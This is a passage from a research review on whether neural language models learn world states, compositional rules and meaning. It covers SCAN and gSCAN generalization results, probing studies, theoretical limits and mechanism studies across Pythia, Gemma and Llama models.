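Predicting only the next step requires less information. In this simple case, the probabilities depend only on the walker's displacement from home divided by the number of steps left. A walker four squares east with eight steps left has the same probabilities as the one above, 9/16 for west and so on, even though it has a longer walk ahead. A network that learns only to predict the next step could treat the two situations as identical.

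The transformers in the study did not compress their hidden states that far. They had only one or two layers, read up to eight moves, and predicted as well as is mathematically possible. The geometry of their hidden states changed during the computation. Just after the first attention step, which combines information from the moves so far, the hidden states closely followed three numbers: the average displacement per step along each axis and the logarithm of the number of steps taken. Together they determine the walker's position and the time.

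A linear map from the three numbers to the hidden states explained 86% to 99% of the variation in the hidden states. This is stronger evidence of a match than a successful probe from the hidden states to the three numbers, because such a probe can succeed even when the hidden states consist mostly of something else. Near the output, the hidden states instead reflected the next-step probabilities, which is almost inevitable because the network computes its output from those states with a linear map.

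The researchers also changed the task without changing the lattice, by giving the walker two possible endpoints or by adding obstacles. With the obstacles, three squares offered the same next moves, but the hidden states just after attention still differed between them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the hidden states at this stage scored 0.95 to 0.97 between well-trained networks for different tasks. The next part of the network adapted the hidden states to the task, and for one pair of networks the similarity fell from 0.82 to 0.43.

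The transformers probably keep the extra information because computing it takes so little work. The attention step gives about the same weight to every move so far and averages them. Opposite moves cancel, so the average is the walker's displacement per step. This averaging discards the order of the moves, which is irrelevant to the future, and leaves the position. The network would need further computation to remove the details that the next step does not require.

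The geometry therefore follows the world first and the immediate prediction later. But in this world, position and time are also exactly what the network needs to predict the *whole* future, so the experiment can't distinguish a network that represents the world from one that represents everything relevant to the future. A lattice with a property that never affects any move, such as the colour of a square, would separate the two.

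### When the text leaves out the situation

People often leave out what their listeners can see. Cheng and Cotterell prove a limit on how well anyone can recover a speaker's intended meaning from an utterance without its context. Here "context" means the whole situation, including the people present and the earlier conversation.

Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how much of it something else removes. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

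H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first part is ambiguity that remains even in context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is small because people usually understand each other. The second part is what the context adds. They also assume that the speaker and listener share the same context and that the listener has no chance to ask a follow-up question. If there are |M| possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one satisfies

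p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is correct. (A second theorem covers continuous meanings, such as colours, and counts a guess as correct if it is close enough.)

For example, if ten meanings are equally likely and the utterance provides no information about them, the formula limits p to 10%, the same as guessing. If every utterance narrows the ten down to two equally likely meanings, the formula limits p to about 86%, although the highest achievable value is 50%.

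Cheng and Cotterell calculated that the intended pronoun in the Mandarin subtitles could be identified at most about 94% of the time. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun when it is present and guesses "I" when it is missing, was right 85% of the time. Since about 80% of the utterances contained the pronoun, the rule must have got only about a quarter of the missing ones right. Decoders trained on the hidden states of six models did not do much better than the rule, even though three of the models had also learned from images. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might get closer to the limit.

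The theorem limits how well one can interpret what a particular speaker intends by an utterance, which is Bender and Koller's relation M. It does not concern the conventional meaning of the words or limit how well a language can be learned. A fluent Mandarin speaker who read one subtitle without watching the programme would face the same limit, and no amount of training text would raise it. But a language model that reads the whole dialogue has part of what Cheng and Cotterell count as context, so the limit for a single utterance does not apply to it directly.

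This is consistent with the positive results on world states. In the robot experiments, the starting grid and the commands determine the world state, so no uncertainty remains and the theorem allows perfect recovery. A list of Othello moves likewise determines the board. If Jin and Rinard had left out the grids and given a probe only the hidden states for `turnRight move`, the robot could have been facing any direction, and even a model that had learned every rule of the language could not have determined which.

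## Testing commands that recombine familiar words

A model that has learned the rules of a language should be able to interpret commands it has never seen. Anyone who knows "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice", because the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its words and on how they combine. This property is called compositionality. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't use it systematically and are therefore poor models of the mind.

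Testing their claim requires a split that includes "jump" and "walk twice" in the training data but holds out "jump twice" for testing. In a generated language, the experimenter can list every command that combines "jump" with other words and remove exactly those from the training data, whereas nobody could reliably remove every paraphrase of "jump twice" from web text.

### SCAN and the missing verb

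Lake and Baroni designed the command language SCAN for such tests. It has four verbs ("walk", "look", "run" and "jump") and the commands "turn left" and "turn right". If ⟦x⟧ stands for the actions that x calls for, and u is any of the verbs, some of the translation rules are:

- ⟦u left⟧ = LTURN ⟦u⟧
- ⟦u opposite left⟧ = LTURN LTURN ⟦u⟧
- ⟦x twice⟧ = ⟦x⟧ ⟦x⟧
- ⟦x₁ after x₂⟧ = ⟦x₂⟧ ⟦x₁⟧

The command "jump opposite left after walk twice" translates to WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. "Jump opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN JUMP, "walk twice" gives WALK WALK, and "after" puts the second phrase's actions first. The remaining words are "right", "thrice", "and", and "around", which makes the agent turn four times and act after each turn.

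The grammar allows 34 phrases without a repetition or a conjunction. Each can be used as it is or followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" brings the total to 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands, of which 7,706 combine "jump" with something else.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks of 180 different designs, five times each. These are the scores of the best design on each split, in percent:

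| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Length | The 16,990 that need at most 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8 |
| New turn | "turn left" alone, and everything without it | "turn left" in combinations | 90.3 |
| New verb | "jump" alone, and everything without it | "jump" in combinations | 1.2 |

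The random split is easy because the parts of each test command occur many times in training, in other combinations. One network got about 93% of the test commands right after training on only 4% of the commands.

The gap between "turn left" and "jump" comes from the training outputs. The action LTURN also appears in the translation of "walk left", so a network can learn how it fits into longer sequences, whereas JUMP appears only by itself. In the hidden states of one network, "run" was close to "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum). The nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had apparently not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

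Even with the high score on "turn left", the remaining errors are odd. One network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. All 45 of its errors were on conjunctions with "turn left" or "turn left thrice" as one half. A person who understood the phrase would hardly make this mistake.

The new-verb split may be unfairly hard, since nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. Lake and Baroni conceded this and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of these commands, the best network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. So the networks could generalize, but they needed many more examples than someone applying a rule would. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) also warned that SCAN does not always test the generalization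 it was designed to test.

### Words that depend on the grid

A SCAN command always calls for the same actions, whatever the agent's surroundings. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) introduced gSCAN, in which the correct actions also depend on a grid of objects. A model receives the grid and a command such as "walk to the small circle", and has to produce the actions that carry out the command in that grid. The objects come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. A circle of size 2 is "the small circle" next to one of size 4 and "the big circle" next to one of size 1, so a model can't learn "small" as the name of a fixed size.

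Ruis and colleagues trained a network that combined a recurrent reader for the command with an image-style reader for the grid. Its scores, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Missing from training | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 97.7 |
| Phrases that call a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0 |
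| Pushing a square of size 3 | 92.5 |
| All but one example of "cautiously" | 0.0 |
| "Pull" combined with "while spinning" | 22.7 |
| Action sequences longer than 15 | 2.1 |

The network probably got its 35% for "small" by guessing. Whenever a command mentioned both size and colour, the grid contained two circles of that colour. The network got 53% of those commands right, about what it would get by picking one of the two circles at random. It had seen circles of size 2 as targets in almost 30,000 training examples, but never as the smaller of two.

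When the target was to the south-west, the network usually attended to the correct square but didn't reach it. It typically walked all the way west, or all the way south, and stopped. In 63% of cases it ended in the right row or column. This looks like a failure to produce an unfamiliar sequence of turns rather than a failure to understand the command.

The network succeeded on only one systematic test, which involved heavy objects that need two pushes to move one grid cell. It had never pushed squares of size 3, but it had pulled them and had pushed circles and cylinders of the same size.

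Later models overcame many of these failures, but not all. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) presented the only network at the time to make some progress on the south-west targets. A year later, *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021) reported that general-purpose models could solve much of the benchmark if attention connected the words with the objects on the grid. Targets to the south-west and the combination of "pull" with "while spinning" remained largely unsolved. Many of the remaining errors resembled those on SCAN and had little to do with the grid.

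### What raised the scores

Changing the architecture helped somewhat on SCAN. *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs* (2019) reported nearly perfect scores on "turn left" for convolutional networks, which process overlapping windows of words. But *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that these networks made unsystematic errors, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

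Some reported failures were partly due to poor training. *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) used better training settings and a different way of encoding word positions to raise a transformer's score from 35% to 81% on COGS, a benchmark in which models translate generated English sentences into logical formulas. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) found that on both SCAN and COGS, average scores on the held-out combinations improved when training continued until the model had fully learned the training set. Researchers who stop training as soon as the ordinary test score levels off can therefore underestimate a model.

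Generalization also depends on the training data. On a version of the SCAN grammar, *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) found that models generalized better when the training distribution had higher entropy, meaning roughly that it was more even. This could partly make up for covering fewer cases. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) gave a transformer patterns with open slots, such as "W₁ opposite W₂ twice", and reached 47.8% on the new-verb split.

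Lake and Baroni (2023) made a larger change in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* by training a transformer on many small languages instead of one. Each training episode uses a new random grammar. The transformer reads a few example commands with their outputs, including a word that appears only by itself, and must then produce the output for a command that combines that word with others. It is then tested, with its weights frozen, on a grammar it has never seen.

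Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of task to 25 people, who studied 14 examples in an invented language and then translated 10 new instructions. Their answers fully followed the rules 80.7% of the time, so people are less reliable at this than the classic argument assumed. The best of the trained transformers got everything right when it gave its most probable answers. When Lake and Baroni sampled its answers instead, it scored 82.4% and made some of the same types of error as people. It had learned these partly from training examples that deliberately included human-like errors.

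Permuting the meanings of words during training on SCAN brought the error on the new-verb split below 1%. The permuted data contains repeated evidence that any verb can take any other verb's place, which the original training data lacked. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the split in similar terms, as templates with slots for action words and direction words. Once a learner treats "jump" as an action word, it has little left to learn. The result of under 1% covers new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

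In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025) scored above 99% on every SCAN split they tried, including the length split. They trained a small transformer on random grammars to interpret commands one step at a time. The transformer reads a command and the grammar's rules, then marks the phrases that must be resolved first under those rules. A separate program replaces each marked phrase with a single placeholder, and the transformer processes the shortened command.

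But the system needs a complete and correct grammar. When Noviello and colleagues randomly shifted the number of words each rule applied to, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 0.07%. They also put the rules before each command for an ordinary transformer trained on SCAN, but it scored only 15.9% on the length split and almost zero on the "jump" split. Their result shows that a transformer can learn to apply written rules reliably, which is easier than inferring the rules from examples.

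### Recent scores without special help

Ordinary training still gives poor results on the hardest splits. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained plain two-layer transformers on the new-verb split, with several schedules for a setting that keeps a network's weights small. The transformers scored zero under every schedule it tried.

Large pretrained models do not automatically do better. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two of them on SCAN, first to imitate the correct answers token by token. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight complete answers to each command and training favours the ones that score above the group's average. The table compares the results with earlier ones, in percent:

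| Model | Length | "turn left" | "jump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent networks (Lake and Baroni, 2018) | 20.8 | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| Transformer trained on SCAN (Noviello and colleagues) | 13.6 | | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation (Fu and Liu) | 11.9 | 69.0 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement (Fu and Liu) | 23.4 | 71.5 | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation (Fu and Liu) | 18.4 | 78.1 | |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, reinforcement (Fu and Liu) | 22.7 | 79.1 | |
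| Transformer given the grammar (Noviello and colleagues) | 99.4 | | 99.7 |

For reinforcement learning, the table shows the better of two ways of scoring answers. Both pretrained models did worse on "turn left" than the best recurrent network of 2018, although that network was selected from 180 designs. The pretrained models are also much smaller and older than the best models of 2026, so their scores don't show what the 2026 models can do.

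They also don't show what a pretrained model can do without further training on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues prompted an OpenAI model to work in steps, as Noviello and colleagues' system did, by breaking each command into simpler ones and solving those in turn. With 14 worked examples in the prompt, the model got at least 99% of commands right, even on the length split. But SCAN has been public since 2017, so a pretrained model may have read the commands that the split is supposed to hold out.

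### Right answers by the wrong method

A high score on a held-out split doesn't prove that a model combines meanings by rule. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) examined a transformer's internals to find out how it solved the task. They trained it from scratch because pretraining data would already have included the sentence structures they wanted to hold out.

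A transformer learned to translate generated English sentences into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". One test used such phrases to describe the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". The transformer was almost perfect on familiar structures, but on this new one it got 47.0% of the translations and 55.3% of the formulas right.

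Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subnetwork, a part of the trained network that does better by itself. The search kept the trained weights fixed and learned only which ones to switch off. With roughly half to two-thirds of the weights left in most layers, accuracy on the new structure rose to about 91% on both tasks. The network had therefore learned a good solution that its other parts obscured. However, the search used some sentences with the new structure, so the 91% doesn't measure generalization without examples. As with a probe, some of the success may come from the search itself.

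To find out how the subnetwork solved the task, they erased grammatical information from its hidden states, layer by layer, until a linear probe could no longer recover it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end brought accuracy close to zero. They then erased only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects. A compositional method needs those boundaries for these sentences, so it should have failed completely. But the subnetwork lost only part of its accuracy, so it must have reached many of the right answers another way.

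In translation, the model developed this other method early. After 200 of the 500 passes through the training data, the subnetwork's accuracy with the grammar erased hardly changed, while the intact subnetwork kept improving, so the part of the solution that depends on grammar apparently developed more slowly. When Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences in which relative clauses described indirect objects, the whole network's score on the new structure rose by about 40 points, but most of the gain disappeared when they erased the relevant grammar.

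"Non-compositional" here means that the subnetwork doesn't rely on the boundaries Kumon and Yanaka chose, so a network that grouped words consistently in some other way would get the same label. The models were also small, and the same search worked much less well for phrases attached to subjects, where the subnetworks reached 57.0% on translation and 12.4% on formulas.

### A rule with one case missing

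*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tested whether models only ever interpolate, that is, predict each new case from its similarity to training examples. The test used a task on which interpolation must fail.

The task is to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, changes step by step. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its own value and its two neighbours' values, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1 and 0 otherwise. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns by ignoring the model's prediction wherever that pattern occurred, so training never directly corrected the model's answer for it.

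Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose correct output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. Let each visible pattern vote for its own output, with weight w₁, w₂ or w₃ depending on how many cells differ. Similar patterns should count at least as much as dissimilar ones, so w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ 0. The votes for 1 minus the votes for 0 are then

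3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃ ≤ 0.

The correct answer can tie the vote but never win it. The same is true for every other hidden pattern, because changing any one cell always reverses the output. Gray extends the proof to several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests, all of which scored 0% on the three-cell patterns.

The proof concerns similarity between the inputs as given. Relabelling the inputs by whether they contain an odd number of 1s would make the hidden case easy to interpolate, but choosing those labels requires already knowing the rule.

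A two-layer transformer could find the missing output because Gray had it predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next step. An error on the hidden pattern at one step leads to errors at the next, in places where training does correct the model. Gray checked that two steps of visible values are enough to determine the hidden outputs, but one step is not. The training data therefore contained evidence about the missing output without showing it directly, much as the final grids in the Karel experiment carry evidence about the worlds in between.

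Success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the length of training. Gray counted a run as successful if it got at least 70% of the hidden cases right. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all on two of the eight patterns. For the other six patterns, Gray trained for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. All 10 runs succeeded on each of four patterns, but only 3 of 10 and 4 of 10 succeeded on the other two. In two fully successful models, the function that Gray recovered from the network had the structure of XOR.

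Gray presents this as proof of what a transformer can do and does not claim that any large language model does it. Interpolation is guaranteed to fail only for pure XOR, and the models and tasks are very small. The training method is also unusual. On a related rule, all ten runs succeeded when the model passed its probabilities from step to step, but only one succeeded when it first rounded them to 0 or 1, and none did when it predicted a single step.

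A second experiment used ordinary next-token training and is closer to a SCAN split. A transformer was given the results of applying two operations in a row to whole numbers, and had to identify the operations and apply them to a new number. The seven operations make 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left one pair out of training at a time. Averaged over all 49, the transformer got 41.8% of the missing pair's problems right, compared with 4.3% for the best interpolation method. On four pairs that Gray examined more closely, accuracy dropped sharply when the model didn't write out the intermediate results, from 73.2% to 29.1% on one of them.

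The transformer did much better than interpolation but did not combine the operations reliably. Gray also wrote a program that worked out a table for each operation from the training examples and then combined the tables. On each of the seven pairs with detailed results, the program scored at least 99%, while the transformer scored between 12% and 73%.

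## Carrying the results over to large language models

People who cite the Karel or Othello experiments when discussing large language models may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence before it applies to a large model.

| Claim | Example from a testbed | Further evidence needed for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A network can learn what commands do by predicting tokens | None to refute a general denial, but a direct test to show that a given model does it |
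| It happens by a certain mechanism | A transformer encodes the board and derives legal moves from it | Interventions on the same mechanism inside the large model |
| It is learned in a certain order | Form comes before meaning | Saved versions from the large model's training, and equally hard tests of form and meaning |
| It is beyond a kind of model | A plain transformer can't use "jump" in new combinations | A proof that covers the large model, or failures that persist as models and training data grow |

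Size matters least for the first claim. Bender and Koller's argument concerns what any learner can get from form alone, so one controlled counterexample would refute it, however small the network. But the network in that counterexample must have learned from form alone. The Karel model's training text contained grids, which some critics would count as more than form. The training text used by Wu and colleagues comes closer because it consisted only of equations between logical formulas, though a critic could still treat each equation as a statement about meaning.

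If one small network has learned the rules of its language, it is a counterexample to the claim that no network can, but it doesn't show whether a given large model has done the same for English. A small network's failure is also little evidence that every network will fail.

### From world state to meaning

Even in a testbed, a successful probe is not enough to show that a network has a world model, and still more is needed to show that it has learned meaning. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, by Kenneth Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, offers a testable definition of a world model.

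Let w be the state of the world. An observation function α turns it into the network's input, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into hidden states. Let φ be a simple function that reduces the world to a few properties of interest, such as the robot's direction. The hidden states contain a world model if some simple function g can recover those properties from them:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

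In the Karel experiment, α produces the text and g is the probe. The two sides have to agree only approximately. Both φ and g must be simple, because otherwise one could choose any g and call its output a model of the world, and every network would qualify.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg then distinguish several properties that a world model can have:

- It is learned if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input.
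- It is emergent if no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- It is causal if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way.
- It is local if it works only for some inputs.

The first of these is hard to establish for large models. Researchers have used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' hidden states. But simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of many such facts, so the model may have taken the map from its training text instead of computing it. One possible check is to pass the input through a random function and see whether the probe still works, much as Li and colleagues did with an untrained Othello network.

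The encoded Othello board also counts as emergent, because many boards allow the same moves, so nobody could reconstruct the board from the model's output alone. By contrast, the grid walkers' last hidden states reflected the next-step probabilities, which are their output.

A world model can be causal even if it controls only part of what the network does. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Fixing the neuron's value at one made the network write positive text, and fixing it at zero made the text negative, though the neuron generally did not determine the next character.

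Li, Viégas and Wattenberg speculate that researchers can hope to find at most local world models in general-purpose systems. A large model might track the board while it processes a transcript of a game, but represent nothing comparable while it continues a novel. Researchers could then learn little about how the model represents the novel from a probe trained on game transcripts.

Their definition concerns what the network represents internally, whereas Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi models by the routes they allow. This is partly why there are two readings of the random-walk taxi model. A lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe without containing a world model under this definition. The definition also requires a network only to represent the current state, not to be able to work out what an action would do.

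A network could have a world model of this kind without its hidden states being *about* anything beyond the text. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes up this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* A structural correspondence exists when relations among a network's internal states match relations among things outside the network. For example, researchers found that words for similar colours, such as "violet" and "blue", tend to produce similar activations in BERT, and the pattern modestly resembles a map of how people perceive colours.

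Williams argues that such matches can't be enough for representation because they are easy to find. A match may be a coincidence or a side effect of a match with something else. For example, people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a network that captured only how the words are used would also resemble the colours.

Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the match, which involves two conditions. The first is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing responds to the internal relations. The shades of grey of a person's neurons would represent nothing even if they happened to match something in the environment, because the brain doesn't respond to the shades. The second is success relevance, meaning that how well the system does its task depends on how closely the internal relations match the outside ones.

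There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick extracted a vector from a model that was naming the capital of Poland and added it while the model processed other countries. After this edit, a model about to produce "China" tended to produce "Beijing" instead. The edit had no effect in 37% of cases. Edits to the hidden state changed the next move much more reliably in Othello and the taxi world.

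Success relevance is harder to show because it depends on what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people haven't heard yet and still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, even though it has correctly predicted the most probable next word. Similarly, suppose an engineer rewires the Karel robot after training so that `turnRight` turns it left. The model would still write the same programs, which would remain excellent predictions of the corpus but no longer take the robot where it should go.

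Williams proposes deciding between these tasks by looking at the history of the behaviour. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because such things were usually food, so the frog succeeds when it catches food. Next-token training corrects a model whenever it predicts the wrong token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Training on human preferences is different because people judge an answer partly by comparing what it says with the facts.

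A sceptic can conclude that the testbeds establish only the first condition. The rules of Othello determine which transcripts are possible, so an internal structure that matches the board also matches the statistics of the transcripts. Because the two matches always occur together in the training data, the experiments can't show which one explains the model's success. On the favourable reading, the distinction hardly matters for an abstract world, because a board consists only of its squares, discs and rules.

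The favourable reading is convincing for Othello, but it doesn't extend to coconuts or capitals, which exist outside any transcript. For those, Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained only on text represent the real thing, and the argument relies on how developers train large models. A testbed could help here if researchers ran the Karel model's programs during training and rewarded the model when a program produced the right grid. Success would then depend on what the commands do to the robot, not only on which commands the corpus contains.

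### What small testbeds leave out

Testbeds also differ from large models in vocabulary, noise, sampling, tasks and size. Each difference weakens a different inference.

In a closed vocabulary, every form can have a single fixed meaning, so that `move` is always the same command. In English, "much less" introduces a contrast in "I couldn't lift a pebble, much less a boulder" but compares quantities in "it costs much less". When linguists checked 100 examples from a large corpus, "much less" introduced such a contrast in only 44, and "never mind" did so in 31. A learner of English therefore has to work out which meaning a phrase has before it can connect form and meaning. This makes it risky to assume that what is possible in an artificial language is also possible in English.

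The lack of noise in generated languages mainly affects whether claims about mechanism carry over to large language models. When every Othello transcript obeys the rules, a network keeps predicting better as it tracks the board more accurately. People writing about a game make mistakes and leave things out, so a large model trained on their text may gain little from exact tracking and may instead learn a method that needs less computation.

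Findings about the order in which a model learns things may not carry over from a corpus that is sampled uniformly. Each Karel command makes up about a fifth of the commands in the corpus, so all of them appear in training almost at once. In the text used to train the Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, "let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens and "never mind" about 800 times. A large model may learn one thing later than another simply because it is rarer in the training text.

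Because the Othello model is trained on a single task, it never has to detect when what it has learned applies. A large language model has to detect that a text is about Othello, and it might fail to use a good representation of the game because the prompt resembles some other kind of text. A mechanism that researchers find in one setting may therefore not operate in another.

The small size of the networks tested matters most for claims that a kind of model cannot do something, because a larger network with the same design and the same sort of data might succeed.

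### When findings recur in other networks

Two networks with the same design and training text can still differ, because training starts from random numbers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what justifies extending a finding from one network to another. Researchers usually want general conclusions about language models but examine only a few, and nobody knows what a representative sample would look like.

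It is also unclear when two networks have the "same" mechanism. Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

- function: parts of both networks do the same job
- position: the parts are in the same layer or at the same relative depth
- development: they appear at the same stage of training
- relation: they interact with other parts in the same way
- configuration: they correspond to similar regions in the space of weights or activations

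For a result to carry over, something in the large model must at least serve the same function as in the small one. A large model might, for example, encode a board as the Othello network does, but in different layers and after a different amount of training.

Trott tested two of these, position and development, on attention heads, the components through which a transformer brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head divides its attention among the tokens so far. Some heads look mostly at the token immediately before. If Aₕ(i, j) is the share of attention that head h gives token j when it processes token i, the head's score on a text of n tokens is

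Rₕ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ Aₕ(i, i − 1).

A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the previous token. Trott computed the scores on English stories for Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine training runs of each size and 16 versions saved during training.

In all four model sizes, strong heads of this kind appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to the highest score in every network accounted for 95% of the variation. The curves of two runs had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when their sizes differed. Larger models started slightly earlier, improved faster and reached higher scores.

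The position of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, although only the random starting point differed. The layer in which a small model does something is therefore weak evidence of where a large model will do it.

The consistent timing supports only limited conclusions about generalization. Attending to the previous token helps predict almost any text, and all the models had the same basic design and training data. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that generalization should work at least there. Trott also measured only where the heads attended and did not test what the networks did with the information, so it is still an assumption that the heads share a function. An Othello network differs from a large language model in size, data and task, which is a much larger difference than any between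 the models in this test.

If automated tools can soon find the mechanisms in each new model, researchers may not need to generalize from old ones. Trott answers that they would still need a way to say which mechanisms are alike. Even so, such tools would make testbed results less important as evidence and more useful as suggestions of where to look for mechanisms.

### One mechanism in four large models

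Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, describe a mechanism that does recur in large models. They showed models a series of false sums, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then asked for 3+3. The answer that fits the pattern is 7. All six models they tried, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, could follow the pattern to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Llama-3 (8 billion) and Phi-4 (14 billion) were nearly perfect after eight examples.

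To find out where the extra 1 comes from, Ye and colleagues ran Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) on correct sums and on sums shifted by 1. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from the first run into the second. If this changed the answer from 7 back to 6, the head had helped to add 1.

Three groups of attention heads mattered. The model predicts 2 where the example 1+1=3 has a 3, and heads in one group apparently register the discrepancy. At the equals sign of the final sum, a second group attends to those earlier answers and retrieves the shift. A third group, in the last layers, seems to combine the shift with the ordinary sum. Replacing the output of six heads in the second group reduced accuracy on shifted sums from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

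One head raised the probability of the next number, and another raised the probabilities of all the larger digits. No single head added 1; the correct shift appeared only when Ye and colleagues combined the heads' outputs. The heads they first identified accounted for 78% of the effect, so other parts of the network also contribute.

The same three groups appear in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral, although the third was less distinct in Mistral. In Trott's terms, function and relation are largely the same across the models, but position is only loosely similar. The second group is in layers 23 to 26 of 32 in Llama-3 and in the last two of 32 in Mistral. Quality also varied, and in Llama-2, the oldest of the four models, the heads' combined effect was closer to adding 2.

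Gemma-2 reused these heads for other tasks, including a cipher that moves each letter along the alphabet and multiple-choice questions whose answers were shifted by one letter. The heads also helped with addition in base 8, where 25+16 is 43. The base-8 answer differs from the ordinary base-10 sum only in some problems. In the two kinds of problem where it differs, the model still gave the base-10 sum 68% and 83% of the time.

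This case suggests how a mechanism from one set of models can help researchers study another. The first two groups of heads resemble induction heads, which let a model repeat a pairing from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Inspector Quillfeather", induction heads make "Quillfeather" more likely after the next "Inspector". Researchers had already found induction heads in models of various sizes, and Ye and colleagues used the resemblance to work out what the new heads might be doing. But they still had to intervene in each large model to confirm this.

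Mechanisms for tracking world states have carried over less reliably. CodeLlama does not keep track of the boxes step by step, the way the taxi transformer tracks its position, so a researcher who expected it to would have looked for the wrong mechanism.

### Does form come before meaning?

The Karel model wrote typical-looking programs before it wrote correct ones. Language models may also learn form before meaning, but two studies of models trained on English contradict each other about the order.

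*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) studies "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. A model may have already learned this from other text about rocks, so the researchers compared the sentence with a version that uses "or" instead of "let alone".

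After each version, they compared two continuations, one stating that lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one and the other that it is harder. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of a text's probability, measures how unexpected the model finds it. Let

Δ = surprisal("harder") − surprisal("easier").

The model is correct if Δ is greater after "let alone" than after "or". If Δ is 3 after "let alone" and 2 after "or", the model favours the true statement in both cases, but more strongly after "let alone". Guessing would be right half the time.

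To test form, Scivetti and colleagues checked whether models preferred grammatical uses of "let alone" to ungrammatical ones. The sentence "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" sounds wrong because "let alone" normally needs a negative, but it is fine with "and" instead.

Across 19 versions saved during the training of a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, the score on form peaked long before the score on meaning. The model also learned to respond to sentences that imply something false, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", so it wasn't relying only on learned facts about rocks.

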